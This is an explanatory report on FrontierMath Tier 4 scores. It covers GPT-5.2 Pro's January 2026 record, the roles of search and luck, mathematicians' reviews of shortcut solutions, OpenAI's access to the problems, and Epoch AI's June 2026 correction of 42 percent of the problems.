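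The pattern supports the idea that search helped, but it could have other causes. Epoch AI graded ChatGPT Agent's answers, but OpenAI conducted the runs, and OpenAI's setup may have differed in more than search. On a single run, ChatGPT Agent solved 27 percent of the problems and GPT-5 solved 29 percent. ChatGPT Agent moved ahead only over repeated runs, with 49 percent solved after 16 runs compared with 45 percent for GPT-5. Search may therefore have helped ChatGPT Agent solve more problems, but only occasionally.

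ChatGPT Agent needed 16 runs to solve its 14 extra problems, which were about 5 percent of the set. The same share of Tier 4 would be two problems. On this rough estimate, search would explain only a small part of the seven-problem gap.

A later case shows how search could matter on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by using a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI does not say whether the model found it online or remembered it from training.

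### The website and luck

The only direct comparison between the website and the scaffold is still Epoch AI's pair of GPT-5 Pro runs, in which the model solved six problems each time. Only the website run had web search, so the comparison is also evidence on whether search helps.

The equal totals are weak evidence that neither has a large effect, and GPT-5.2 Pro may use search better than GPT-5 Pro did. In the same round of tests, Grok 4 Heavy had both search and parallel agents but finished behind GPT-5 Pro and Deep Think, so having both does not guarantee a high score.

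GPT-5 Pro's second run added two problems that the first had missed, so Pro's internal computation does not exhaust what the model can do.

Luck contributed to the January gap. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI corrected a faulty problem statement and gave the new version to every model that had scored above 10 percent on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it. GPT-5.2 at xhigh, which uses more computation than high, did not. Standard GPT-5.2 could therefore solve at least one of the problems that separated it from Pro, and if it had done so at xhigh, it would have trailed by six problems instead of seven.

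Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap (the p-value is between about 0.02 and 0.07). That would require the standard model to have had several near misses like this one, or Pro to have had several lucky successes.

### How to separate the causes

A better experiment would change one condition at a time and keep the problems, model generation and reasoning effort the same.

| Comparison | What it would measure |
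|---|---|
| Standard and Pro, both on the scaffold without search | Extra computation |
| Pro on the scaffold, with and without search | Web search |
| Pro on the website and on the scaffold, both with search | Other effects of the setup |
| Repeated runs under each condition | Luck |

Testers should also run the standard model with and without search, because search may help Pro more. About ten runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of two problems. Judging from the difference between GPT-5 Pro's two runs, a single score has a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 problems. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to less than half a problem. The true standard deviation could be higher, since this estimate comes from only one pair of runs.

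The experiment should also count total tokens. If the standard model used as many tokens as Pro across several attempts and chose its answer by vote, the result would show whether Pro's undisclosed method does better than simple voting with the same computation.

Since GPT-5.6, developers have been able to switch between standard and Pro on the same model, which makes the first comparison easy to set up. OpenAI recommends comparing the two at the same effort. Adding search would require changing the scaffold. Epoch AI said in October 2025 that it planned to experiment with this, but the scaffold it describes for version 2 still offers only Python. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the background mode that OpenAI recommends might avoid the timeouts that led Epoch AI staff to use the website in January.

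## What did mathematicians find when they read the solutions?

The published reviews of the solutions are mostly favourable. In its announcement of the January record, Epoch AI summarised comments from four problem authors on five of the 15 problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. None of the summaries mentions a wrong solution. But one author found the written explanation not rigorous enough, and another noticed that the solutions to both his problems used unintended numerical shortcuts.

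Epoch AI chose which comments to publish, so the five problems are not a random sample of the 15. Two of the four reviewers had also worked with Epoch AI in other roles. Ken Ono was a judge at the Berkeley meeting, and Dan Romik had tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for Epoch AI's 2025 study. But a problem's author knows best what it was supposed to require, and so is well placed to spot a shortcut. The Decoder reported the imprecise explanations but not the shortcuts.

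### The four authors

Joel Hass works in geometry and low-dimensional topology, which studies the properties of shapes such as knots and surfaces that stretching and bending don't change. GPT-5.2 Pro was the first model to solve his problem. He then suggested a different, harder formulation, and the model solved that too. The second solution makes it less likely that the first was a fluke, but it doesn't count towards the 15. It's also little evidence that the model can solve other topology problems, because the two formulations probably draw on much the same mathematics.

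Romik, a number theorist, wrote another of the four newly solved problems. Epoch AI reports that he was impressed. He had also been impressed by Deep Think in 2025, when he tried it on two Tier 4-style problems of his own. According to Epoch AI, it solved the first by recognising which known techniques applied and using them without fully justifying them. It failed on the second, which Romik thought needed more original thinking, although the older o3-mini had once solved it, to his amazement. He concluded that Deep Think lacked the originality and deep reasoning of a good human mathematician. He could therefore be impressed by a model and still rank it well below a good mathematician, and Epoch AI does not report in its summary whether GPT-5.2 Pro changed his mind.

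GPT-5.2 (xhigh) had already solved Ono's problem, which is also in number theory. Ono reviewed the solution favourably overall but thought its prose explanation lacked some rigour. The model may have worked out the whole argument and left steps out of the write-up, or it may never have worked out those steps. Reviewers can rarely tell which, because AI companies usually don't release a model's raw reasoning. The scoring also doesn't encourage complete proofs.

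Jay Pantone works in analytic combinatorics, which uses methods from calculus and complex analysis to count large collections of objects. He wrote two of the problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved. GPT-5 had already solved one and GPT-5.1 the other. Pantone judged the solutions valid, but both used numerical shortcuts. Epoch AI's summary doesn't describe the shortcuts or specify whether Ono and Pantone reviewed GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions or those of the earlier models.

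### How a pattern can replace a proof

A correct answer on FrontierMath shows that the model found the right value, but not that it proved the result or did the work the problem's author intended. In the invented exercise below, a solver can skip the proof.

A floor is 3 squares wide and 2,000 squares long. In how many ways can dominoes cover it exactly, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares?

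The solver can start with much shorter floors and have a computer count every arrangement.

| Length of floor | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 11 |
| 6 | 41 |
| 8 | 153 |

From the third row on, each number is four times the previous one, minus the one before that: 4 × 11 − 3 = 41, and 4 × 41 − 11 = 153. If the rule continues, a floor of length 10 should have 4 × 153 − 41 = 571 arrangements, and the computer confirms this. Applying the rule another 995 times gives a number with 572 digits for the full floor. That number is correct and would earn the point, but the solver has not yet proved that the rule holds beyond length 10.

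To prove it, find the first place where a straight cut across the floor would not slice through a domino. If the piece before the cut is two squares long, the dominoes in it can lie in three ways. For every longer even length there are exactly two ways. Write a(k) for the number of arrangements on a floor of length 2k, with a(0) = 1 for an empty floor. Then

a(k) = 3a(k−1) + 2a(k−2) + 2a(k−3) + … + 2a(0).

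Subtracting the same equation for a(k−1) leaves a(k) = 4a(k−1) − a(k−2). This proves the rule from the table for every length.

A large answer does not prevent this kind of shortcut, because the solver extrapolates from small cases. Pantone's shortcuts may have worked this way, since counting problems often have small cases that a computer can handle. They may also have been of another kind, such as calculating a constant to many decimal places and recognising its exact value.

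Epoch AI saw Deep Think extrapolate in this way on a variant of a public sample problem, which is easier than the private ones. The problem concerns a procedure for sorting a list of numbers, and its solution depends on a formula published in 2020. Deep Think sometimes recalled the formula, although in one example it credited the wrong paper. When it tried to derive the formula itself, it succeeded only by calculating small cases and guessing the general pattern. The calculations impressed Epoch AI, but it noted that Deep Think had avoided developing a deeper understanding of the subject. This strategy is not supposed to work on the real FrontierMath problems.

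Sometimes the reasoning behind a correct answer is wrong. Epoch AI also gave Deep Think a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students in which graders mark written proofs. A snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, where monsters are hidden in 2,022 of the cells, and it returns to the start whenever it meets one. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing, which is three. Deep Think gave that answer in four of ten tries, each time with completely incorrect reasoning, so a program that checked only the answer would have marked all four correct. It sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then tried to prove that some third attempt must succeed, without describing that attempt. The problem was public before Deep Think's training ended, so the model may have learned the answer in training.

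### How common are shortcuts?

The best evidence comes from a much weaker model. For Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, fourteen mathematicians read 29 records of o3-mini's raw reasoning on FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had supplied the records from its own tests. Thirteen of the 29 ended in a correct answer. Most of those 13 involved no "cheesing", Epoch AI's word for reaching the answer without all the intended reasoning, but a substantial minority did. In one case, o3-mini made a correct conjecture and, without trying to prove it, used it to get the answer.

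Two of the five problems reviewed in January had solutions that used unintended shortcuts. Those five are too few and too selectively chosen to estimate how common shortcuts were across all 15. Epoch AI's announcement contains no author comments on the other ten, including two of the four that no model had solved before.

The rate probably differs from problem to problem. One FrontierMath contributor said that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are. This contributor had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint when writing problems, but another mathematician, Daniel Litt, acknowledged that he had not fully taken in the requirement. Those remarks date from early 2025 and concern the original tiers. The mathematicians who reworked their Tier 4 drafts in Berkeley could close only the loopholes that they or the models of spring 2025 had found.

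### The 2011 preprint

A model can also skip work by finding that someone has already done it. According to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro apparently did this with the 2011 preprint (a paper posted before journal review), which the problem's author had not known about.

Using the preprint broke no rule, but it changed what the problem tested. The problem's author had expected solvers to work something out, and much of that work was already in the preprint.

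Epoch AI describes a contributor who believed that a formula his problem relied on did not appear in the literature. An AI model then found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks this is a general problem with mathematical benchmarks. In an interview with Epoch AI, he said that a person who gets stuck often has to realise that some intermediate result might be true and then prove it or track it down, which takes a lot of reasoning. A model that has memorised the literature already has the result, so a question that tests a person's reasoning can mostly test the model's knowledge. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggested that some questions end up testing "can you read a PDF?", and Litt agreed.

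Deep Think's results on FrontierMath loosely fit this explanation. The problem writers had rated each Tier 1 to 3 problem from 1 to 5 for the background knowledge, precision and creativity it required. Deep Think did somewhat worse on problems that required more background (a correlation of −0.22) or more precision (−0.24). The correlation with creativity was only −0.09 and not statistically significant. Epoch AI interprets this to mean that a solver who knows more of the earlier work has less to invent. The ratings are subjective, and all three correlations are weak.

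Even a solution that follows the intended approach may need little invention. Jonathan Novak reviewed Deep Think's solution to his Tier 4 problem, which no other developer's model had solved at the time, and found the approach identical to his own. But he said the problem belonged to a fairly large class from random matrix theory that can all be solved with essentially the same argument.

### Should shortcuts count?

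Litt would give models credit for long, dull solutions. He considers grinding through a calculation a valuable skill and points out that mathematicians have always used tools. One of his examples is the proof of the four colour theorem, which relies on a computer to check a huge number of cases. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. When he judges a model's solution, Litt asks whether he would have been excited if a person had produced it.

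Bartosz Naskręcki, who had once called AI "a very advanced calculator", according to NDTV, also praised an unexpected solution to his own problem. GPT-5.4's one successful run used what he described as a very nice summation trick and did not need the most advanced mathematical machinery. He considered it good mathematics, commenting "This isn't a bad hack," according to Garry's List's *GPT-5.4 Cracked a 20-Year Math Problem*, which collects his posts about the solution. He also read the model's ten failed runs, each of which tried a slightly different tactic without reaching the critical step, and concluded that its reasoning was still fragile.

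These arguments are convincing when a solution is complete, even if it is surprising or tedious, but weaker when the solver has only fitted a pattern. In the domino exercise, a solver who extrapolates can confirm the rule only because the program already has the correct answer. An open problem has no stored answer, so mathematicians need a proof to know whether they can trust the pattern.

Burnham also objected, in the interview with Epoch AI, that a dull solution may be good mathematics but still reveal little about what models will be able to do next. Even if a Tier 4 problem could take an expert weeks, as estimated, solving it with a shortcut that bypasses the hard part is no evidence that a model can do weeks of expert work.

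GPT-5.2 Pro earned its points under the rules, and finding a faster route to a correct answer takes skill. But getting 15 answers right does not mean that it produced 15 proofs.

Marking proofs instead would be slow, and experts can disagree or change their minds. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that required proofs. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company first thought its attempt at the second problem was probably correct, and decided it was wrong only after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis. Software can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but FrontierMath does not require one.

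### Why one problem stayed unsolved

After the January run, 31 of the 48 problems had never been solved by any model. Epoch AI reports that one author thinks models fail on his problem because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. He had met the problem in his own research, where he needed a proof, and found that the truth was more subtle.

A classic puzzle shows how this can happen. Straight lines join every pair of chosen points on a circle, and no three lines cross at the same place inside. With two, three, four and five points, the lines divide the circle into 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31 regions, not the 32 you would naturally expect from doubling.

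Anyone who tried to prove the doubling rule would soon run into trouble. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every line it crosses. Every crossing comes from a different set of four points, so the number of regions for n points is

1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

For large n, this grows roughly like the fourth power of n, far slower than doubling. With 100 points there are 3,926,176 regions, while the doubling rule gives a 30-digit number.

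Checking one more case exposes the mistake in this puzzle. But the first exception in a research problem may be far beyond the cases a computer can check, and then trying to prove the assumption may be the only way to discover that it is false.

The author's explanation fits what the mathematicians saw in o3-mini, which used a conjecture without trying to prove it. The conjecture was true, and the model received credit. When only the answer is checked, a model loses credit for an unproved assumption only if it leads to a wrong answer. Problems like this author's, where the obvious assumption is false, are therefore a better test of whether a model checks its own reasoning.

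## Did OpenAI's access to some of the problems affect the score?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI withholds the other 20 from OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 problems OpenAI has and ten of the 20 withheld problems in January 2026.

If GPT-5.2 Pro had failed on every problem OpenAI had seen, it would still have solved 10 of 48, or 21 percent, one more than Gemini 3 Pro's record of nine. OpenAI's access therefore added at most five problems to the score. There is no sign that it added any, but the problems OpenAI had seen seem to be harder than the held-out ones, which could hide a small effect.

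### How OpenAI came to own the problems

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems for what became Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else, so companies such as Google can't study the problems as OpenAI can.

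Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath, up from at most 2 percent for earlier models. The same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of them.

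Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for the work. In January 2025 one of Epoch AI's contractors complained about this on the forum LessWrong, and the press covered the dispute. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose how much it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

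Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch AI acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work, even if it could not publicly name OpenAI, and should have done so more systematically. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. By then OpenAI had commissioned a further set of harder problems.

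Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access in training o3, but the company had not replied by the time the article appeared. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, later wrote on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That statement does not cover GPT-5.2, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to check it. They have to look in the scores for signs of overfitting, in which a model does better on particular problems because of earlier exposure to them.

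### Two different scores for o3

OpenAI reported a score of 25.2 percent for o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the figure was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a separate set of problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. That set was still in preparation at the time.

In Epoch AI's own test, published on 18 April 2025, o3 scored only about 10 percent. Crouse (2025) points out in *OpenAI’s o3* that both the model and the benchmark had changed since December. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3, while Epoch AI tested the public one. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public model for cost, speed and everyday use.

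The amount of computation may also have differed. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that the model passed 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", and Gülen (2025) reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful scaffold, and that the scores may have differed because OpenAI's test covered 180 problems and the later one covered 290.

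The larger problem set can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2 percent on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Assuming that nearly all the old problems were still in the larger set, o3 would have scored about 16 percent on it by solving the same 45 and none of the new problems. It scored 10 percent, so it must have missed at least about 16 problems that it had solved in OpenAI's test.

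Memorised answers are a poor explanation for this drop, because a model that had learned the answers could have given them to Epoch AI too. Less computation or a smaller model explains it better. But the public o3 was a different model, so its low score does not rule out that earlier exposure helped the pre-release version.

A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. OpenAI reported 32 percent and Epoch AI measured 11 percent, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. OpenAI also reported 28 percent on what was then the hardest tier, which was surprisingly close to its overall score. When Epoch AI tested o3-mini at medium effort, the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. Memorisation could produce scores that barely fall with difficulty, because the answer to a hard problem is no harder to recall than the answer to an easy one. A stronger scaffold or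 a different selection of problems could have the same effect, and Epoch AI said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

Epoch AI staff ran and graded the January 2026 test of GPT-5.2 Pro, so the score does not rely on OpenAI's measurements. What the model had learned before the test could still have affected the score.

### Scores on the exposed and held-out problems

The protection is stricter on Tier 4 than on the lower tiers. For Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI has every problem statement and lacks only some of the solutions. Epoch AI has given it neither the statements nor the solutions for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4.

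Three OpenAI models did worse on the problems OpenAI had access to than on the held-out ones. A model that had overfitted to the accessible problems would be expected to do better on them.

| Model | Exposed problems solved | Held-out problems solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
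| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |

The p-values are original calculations using Fisher's exact test. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 solved problems were scattered at random among the 48, an average of 8.75 would be exposed problems. The chance of five or fewer would be 2.0 percent, and the chance of a surplus at least as unlikely, 13 or more, would be 0.7 percent. The p-value is the sum, about 0.027.

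Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro's results showed "no evidence of over-fitting". This is correct, and the results also rule out wholesale memorisation, because the model missed 23 of the 28 exposed problems even though OpenAI has the answers to all of them.

GPT-5's results on the lower tiers suggest the same. It solved 134 of the 290 problems at least once in Epoch AI's 32 runs. By Epoch AI's count in March 2026, OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290. Even if all 134 were among those 237, GPT-5 failed in every run on the other 103.

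Epoch AI described the difference between the two groups as not statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro, which agrees with the p-value of 0.07. GPT-5 Pro's figures are from Epoch AI's October 2025 report. A grading correction in January credited GPT-5 Pro with solving one more problem, but Epoch AI did not publish which group that problem belonged to. The difference would not be significant in either case (p = 0.14 or 0.46).

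The three results are not independent, because all three models were tested on the same 48 problems, and a later model usually solves many of the problems that an earlier one did. If the held-out group by chance contains more problems that suit OpenAI's models, the same imbalance will appear in all three results.

### Why the exposed problems may be harder

Access to a problem should not make a model worse at it, so the difference in GPT-5.2 Pro's results is more likely to come from the problems themselves. The ones OpenAI had access to may be harder for language models, or more of them may be faulty, since a model can't get credit for a correct solution if the stored answer is wrong. The difference could also be due to chance, because a p-value of 0.03 is not especially small.

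Other companies' models did not do well on the exposed problems either. After the January run, the other models Epoch AI had tested had solved only two problems that GPT-5.2 Pro had missed. All the models together, including GPT-5.2 Pro, had therefore solved at most seven of the 28 exposed problems and at least ten of the 20 held-out ones.

Epoch AI's descriptions of the Tier 4 arrangement do not give the method it used to choose the 20 problems. For Tiers 1 to 3, it withheld solutions at random, according to the conflict-of-interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues. If the Tier 4 choice was also random, any difference in difficulty between the two groups is due to chance. If Epoch AI instead sent OpenAI the problems that were finished first, for example, the groups could differ systematically in their authors, their fields, or how thoroughly reviewers had checked them.

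Either way, a difference in difficulty weakens the test for overfitting. Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved only three exposed problems, instead of five, without OpenAI's access. Its total would have been 13 of 48, or 27 percent, so access would have added four percentage points. But even with that help, its success rate on the exposed problems would have been far below its 50 percent on the held-out ones, so the comparison would have looked as reassuring as it does now.

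A fairer test would use a model from a company without access to measure how hard each group is. Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nine problems, is the obvious choice. If three of those were exposed and six held out, GPT-5.2 Pro's five and ten would be two-thirds more in each group, and the comparison would not suggest that access had helped. If one was exposed and eight held out, four of the six problems in GPT-5.2 Pro's lead would come from the exposed group, which would look more suspicious. Epoch AI graded both models and could make this comparison, but its January announcement gives the split only for GPT-5.2 Pro. With so few solved problems, the test would detect only a large advantage.

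The lower tiers allow a cleaner comparison because Epoch AI chose at random which of those solutions to withhold. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42 percent of the rest. Overfitting would produce a difference in this direction, but Epoch AI again found that the difference was not statistically significant. The published percentages give a p-value of about 0.17 and a 95 percent interval from 4 points in favour of the withheld group to 25 points in favour of the group OpenAI has solutions for. These results are compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one.

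OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems, so this comparison measures only what access to the solutions might add. It also involves a later model and easier problems, so it can't be used to correct GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 score.

### Training on the problems and guiding development with them

The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, covers training a model on the problems and their solutions. But a company can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly testing experimental versions of a model on the problems throughout development and keeping the version that scores highest. OpenAI runs its systems on FrontierMath, as it did with ChatGPT Agent on the lower tiers, but this does not show that it selects versions this way.

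An invented example shows how such choices can inflate a score. A company builds ten versions of a model without training any of them on the benchmark's problems. Each version can reliably solve a different, random 15 percent of research-level problems, so the average version solves about four of the 28 exposed problems. The company keeps the version that solves the most, which on average is about seven, or 26 percent. On the 20 held-out problems, that version still solves only three on average, or 15 percent.

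In practice the effect would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve many of the same problems. Held-out problems can reveal both this kind of overfitting and the kind that comes from training, if they are as difficult as the problems OpenAI had access to.

Comparing scores on the two groups of problems can't reveal a broader use of the exposed ones. OpenAI could study its models' failures on them to learn which areas of research mathematics the models handle badly, then collect or commission other training problems in those areas. If this worked, scores would rise on both groups. The improvement would be real and would not count as overfitting. But Google could not use the problems in the same way, so OpenAI would have an advantage in any comparison between the two companies' models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this with Tier 4.

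Epoch AI also has to send a problem's statement to OpenAI's servers whenever it tests one of the company's models. All 48 statements, including those of the held-out problems, had reached OpenAI this way during the manual run of GPT-5 Pro, three months before the January test. OpenAI could in principle have recovered the statements from its records, but it would have had to work out the answers itself. Nothing suggests that it did, and GPT-5.2 Pro's ten held-out solutions remain the best evidence that the model's score did not depend on prior access.

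## How many of the problems were faulty, and what does that do to the score?

In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 FrontierMath problems (42 percent), including 19 of the 50 in Tier 4. If GPT-5.2 Pro could not earn points on the faulty problems in January, its 15 correct answers came from the roughly 30 sound ones, so it solved about half of those.

### From 1 in 20 to 42 percent

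At the launch in 2024, expert mathematicians checked each problem for mistakes and ambiguities. Besiroglu and colleagues then arranged a second review of a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed a correction. They considered this error rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

In October 2025, Epoch AI gave the launch estimate as 7 percent and did not explain the difference. It then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent of problems, but assumed an error rate of 10 percent to be cautious.

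On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. Version 2 followed on 12 June.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Two of the 43 remaining Tier 4 problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring. The error rate was 38 percent in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 43 percent in the lower tiers. By early December 2026, Epoch AI had listed no further corrections.

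Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced version 2, calls the errors "small but critical". In its notices, Epoch AI does not explain how the review worked or why peer review had missed so much. In *FrontierMath v2* (2026), Digital Applied, a firm that sells AI consulting, applies the ImageNet comparison to the 42 percent figure, but Epoch AI made that comparison about the much lower launch estimate.

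If about 43 percent of the problems were already faulty at launch, the second reviewers caught only about one faulty problem in eight or nine. This figure is rough, because the benchmark had fewer problems then and the two reviews may have counted different things as errors. Reviewers could miss many errors because someone who reads through an author's solution can accept the same hidden assumption as the author, and solving the problem independently might take weeks.

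A strong AI model can help find errors by attempting every problem from scratch. If two models from different companies get the same 600-digit number and the stored answer differs, the models can't both have guessed, so either the stored answer is wrong or they share a mistake. A mathematician can then look for the step where their solutions diverge from the reference solution. Epoch AI has not said whether its review worked this way. The blogger abvx writes in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of the errors, but gives no source.

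### How a correct answer gets no credit

According to Epoch AI's October 2025 report, a problem can have an error in its statement, its stored answer or the program that checks submissions.

A mistake in the author's code can produce a wrong stored answer. If the program for the domino exercise applied the rule 994 times instead of 995, it would store the answer for a floor two squares too short, and every correct solver would be marked wrong.

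A problem statement can omit a necessary assumption. The puzzle about points on a circle requires that no three lines cross at the same place inside, which gives 31 regions for six points. Without that condition, a solver could space the points evenly, so the three longest lines would meet in the centre and there would be only 30 regions. Both answers fit the incomplete question, but the program accepts only one.

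The checker can also reject a correct answer. Suppose the stored answer is 1 + √2 and a model submits √(3 + 2√2). These are equal, since (1 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2, but a program that compares the expressions symbol by symbol, without simplifying them, would mark the submission wrong.

One of the public sample problems for the lower tiers had a faulty statement. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that several models had been submitting 281718171540, which was the right answer to the problem as written. Epoch corrected the statement but didn't change the old scores, because the public set is only for illustration.

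Models can also gain points from faulty problems. If the answer key for the circle puzzle had used the doubling rule, a model that guessed that rule would have received the point, while one that proved the correct formula would not. Correcting such a problem would lower some scores. Since all scores rose in version 2, faults of this kind were probably much less common than faults that made models lose points.

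### The two repairs in January

Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. In one of them, only the grader was wrong, so staff could regrade models' existing answers. Five OpenAI entries each gained a point: GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5 Pro, and standard GPT-5.2 at medium, high and xhigh effort.

The other was the problem with the faulty statement. Regrading could not fix it because the models had answered the wrong question, so the stronger models had to try the corrected version. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved it.

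The repairs added two problems to GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Without them, it would have solved 13 of 48, or 27 percent, which would still have been a record. Gemini 3 Pro's score did not change, so GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over it grew from four problems to six.

Both repairs were reasonable, and Epoch AI applied them to other models as well as the one it was testing. But the new attempts involved some luck, and models that had scored 10 percent or less on Tier 4 did not get one. Epoch AI does not report how staff noticed the faults. If they were checking GPT-5.2 Pro's rejected answers, they would mostly have found faults that lowered its score, and they could have missed faults that lowered only other models' scores until the full review.

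### The January score on sound problems

In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, probably in addition to the two it had repaired in January. Version 2 still has two public problems, so all seven removed problems were presumably private, but up to two of the corrected ones may have been public. That makes 17 to 19 of the 48 problems in the January test faulty and 29 to 31 sound.

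If all 15 of GPT-5.2 Pro's correct answers were on sound problems, it solved between 48 percent (15 of 31) and 52 percent (15 of 29) of the sound problems. This range also assumes that the June review found every faulty problem and flagged no sound ones. If three of the 15 correct answers were on faulty problems, for example, the model solved only 12 of 29 sound ones, or 41 percent.

On the same assumptions, 17 to 19 of the 31 problems still unsolved by any model after the January run were faulty, and only 12 to 14 were sound.

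Faulty problems could also help explain why GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 5 of the 28 exposed problems but 10 of the 20 held-out ones. They could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of them were in the exposed group. If 18 were exposed and one was held out, the model would have solved 5 of the 10 sound exposed problems and 10 of the 19 sound held-out ones, or about half of each. If the faults were spread evenly, it would have solved 5 of 17 and 10 of 12, a wider gap than before. Epoch AI has not published how many of the 19 faulty problems were in each group.

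### Could a model earn points on a faulty problem?

Results on the lower tiers suggest that models were sometimes credited with solving faulty problems. Of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, between 118 and 128 were faulty, depending on how many of the ten public problems were faulty. That leaves 162 to 172 sound ones. By October 2025, the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved 165 of the private problems. If none of those 165 were faulty, the models had solved at least 96 percent of the sound ones. That seems too high, since the best model in June 2026 scored 87 percent on the corrected set. Some of the faults were probably mild, such as a missing condition that most solvers would take for granted.

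But models don't seem to have earned many points on faulty problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 52.4 percent on Tiers 1 to 3, or about 152 of the 290 problems. If all of those 152 were sound, the model solved 88 to 94 percent of the sound problems. It scored 87.7 percent on version 2, according to figures that Digital Applied took from LM Council, a secondary leaderboard. So assuming that faulty problems earned nothing predicts the later score fairly well, although the prediction may be slightly too high.

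The faults also undermine an earlier finding about the limits of AI models. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the models it had tested would solve less than 70 percent of Tiers 1 to 3, even with unlimited reruns. It allowed for 10 percent of the problems being faulty and concluded that the models likely could not solve about 20 percent. With more than 40 percent faulty, there may have been few sound problems that those models could not solve. Epoch AI also gave GPT-5 100 extra attempts at each of ten problems, drawn at random from the 125 that no model had solved, and it solved none of them. That result is also weaker evidence of a limit, because most of the 125 were probably faulty.

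### GPT-5.5 before and after the corrections

GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort had the most striking score increase with version 2. Digital Applied reports that the model's Tier 4 score rose from about 35.4 percent to 72.5 percent, and attributes most of the increase to the corrected problems. Epoch AI's newsletter includes neither figure, and Digital Applied's version 2 scores come from LM Council.

GPT-5.5's old score corresponds to 17 of 48 problems. Its new score is exactly 29 of 40, but the other Tier 4 scores in the same table fit a total of 41. One problem may therefore have gone unscored for GPT-5.5. Counting it would make the score 29 or 30 of 41.

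Removing seven problems that the model had not solved would raise its score to 17 of 41, or 41 percent. To reach 29, it would also have to solve all 12 corrected problems, and to reach 30 it would need one more that it had missed. The corrections could therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. It had solved only 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59 percent. At that rate, its chance of solving all 12 would have been about 1 in 600.

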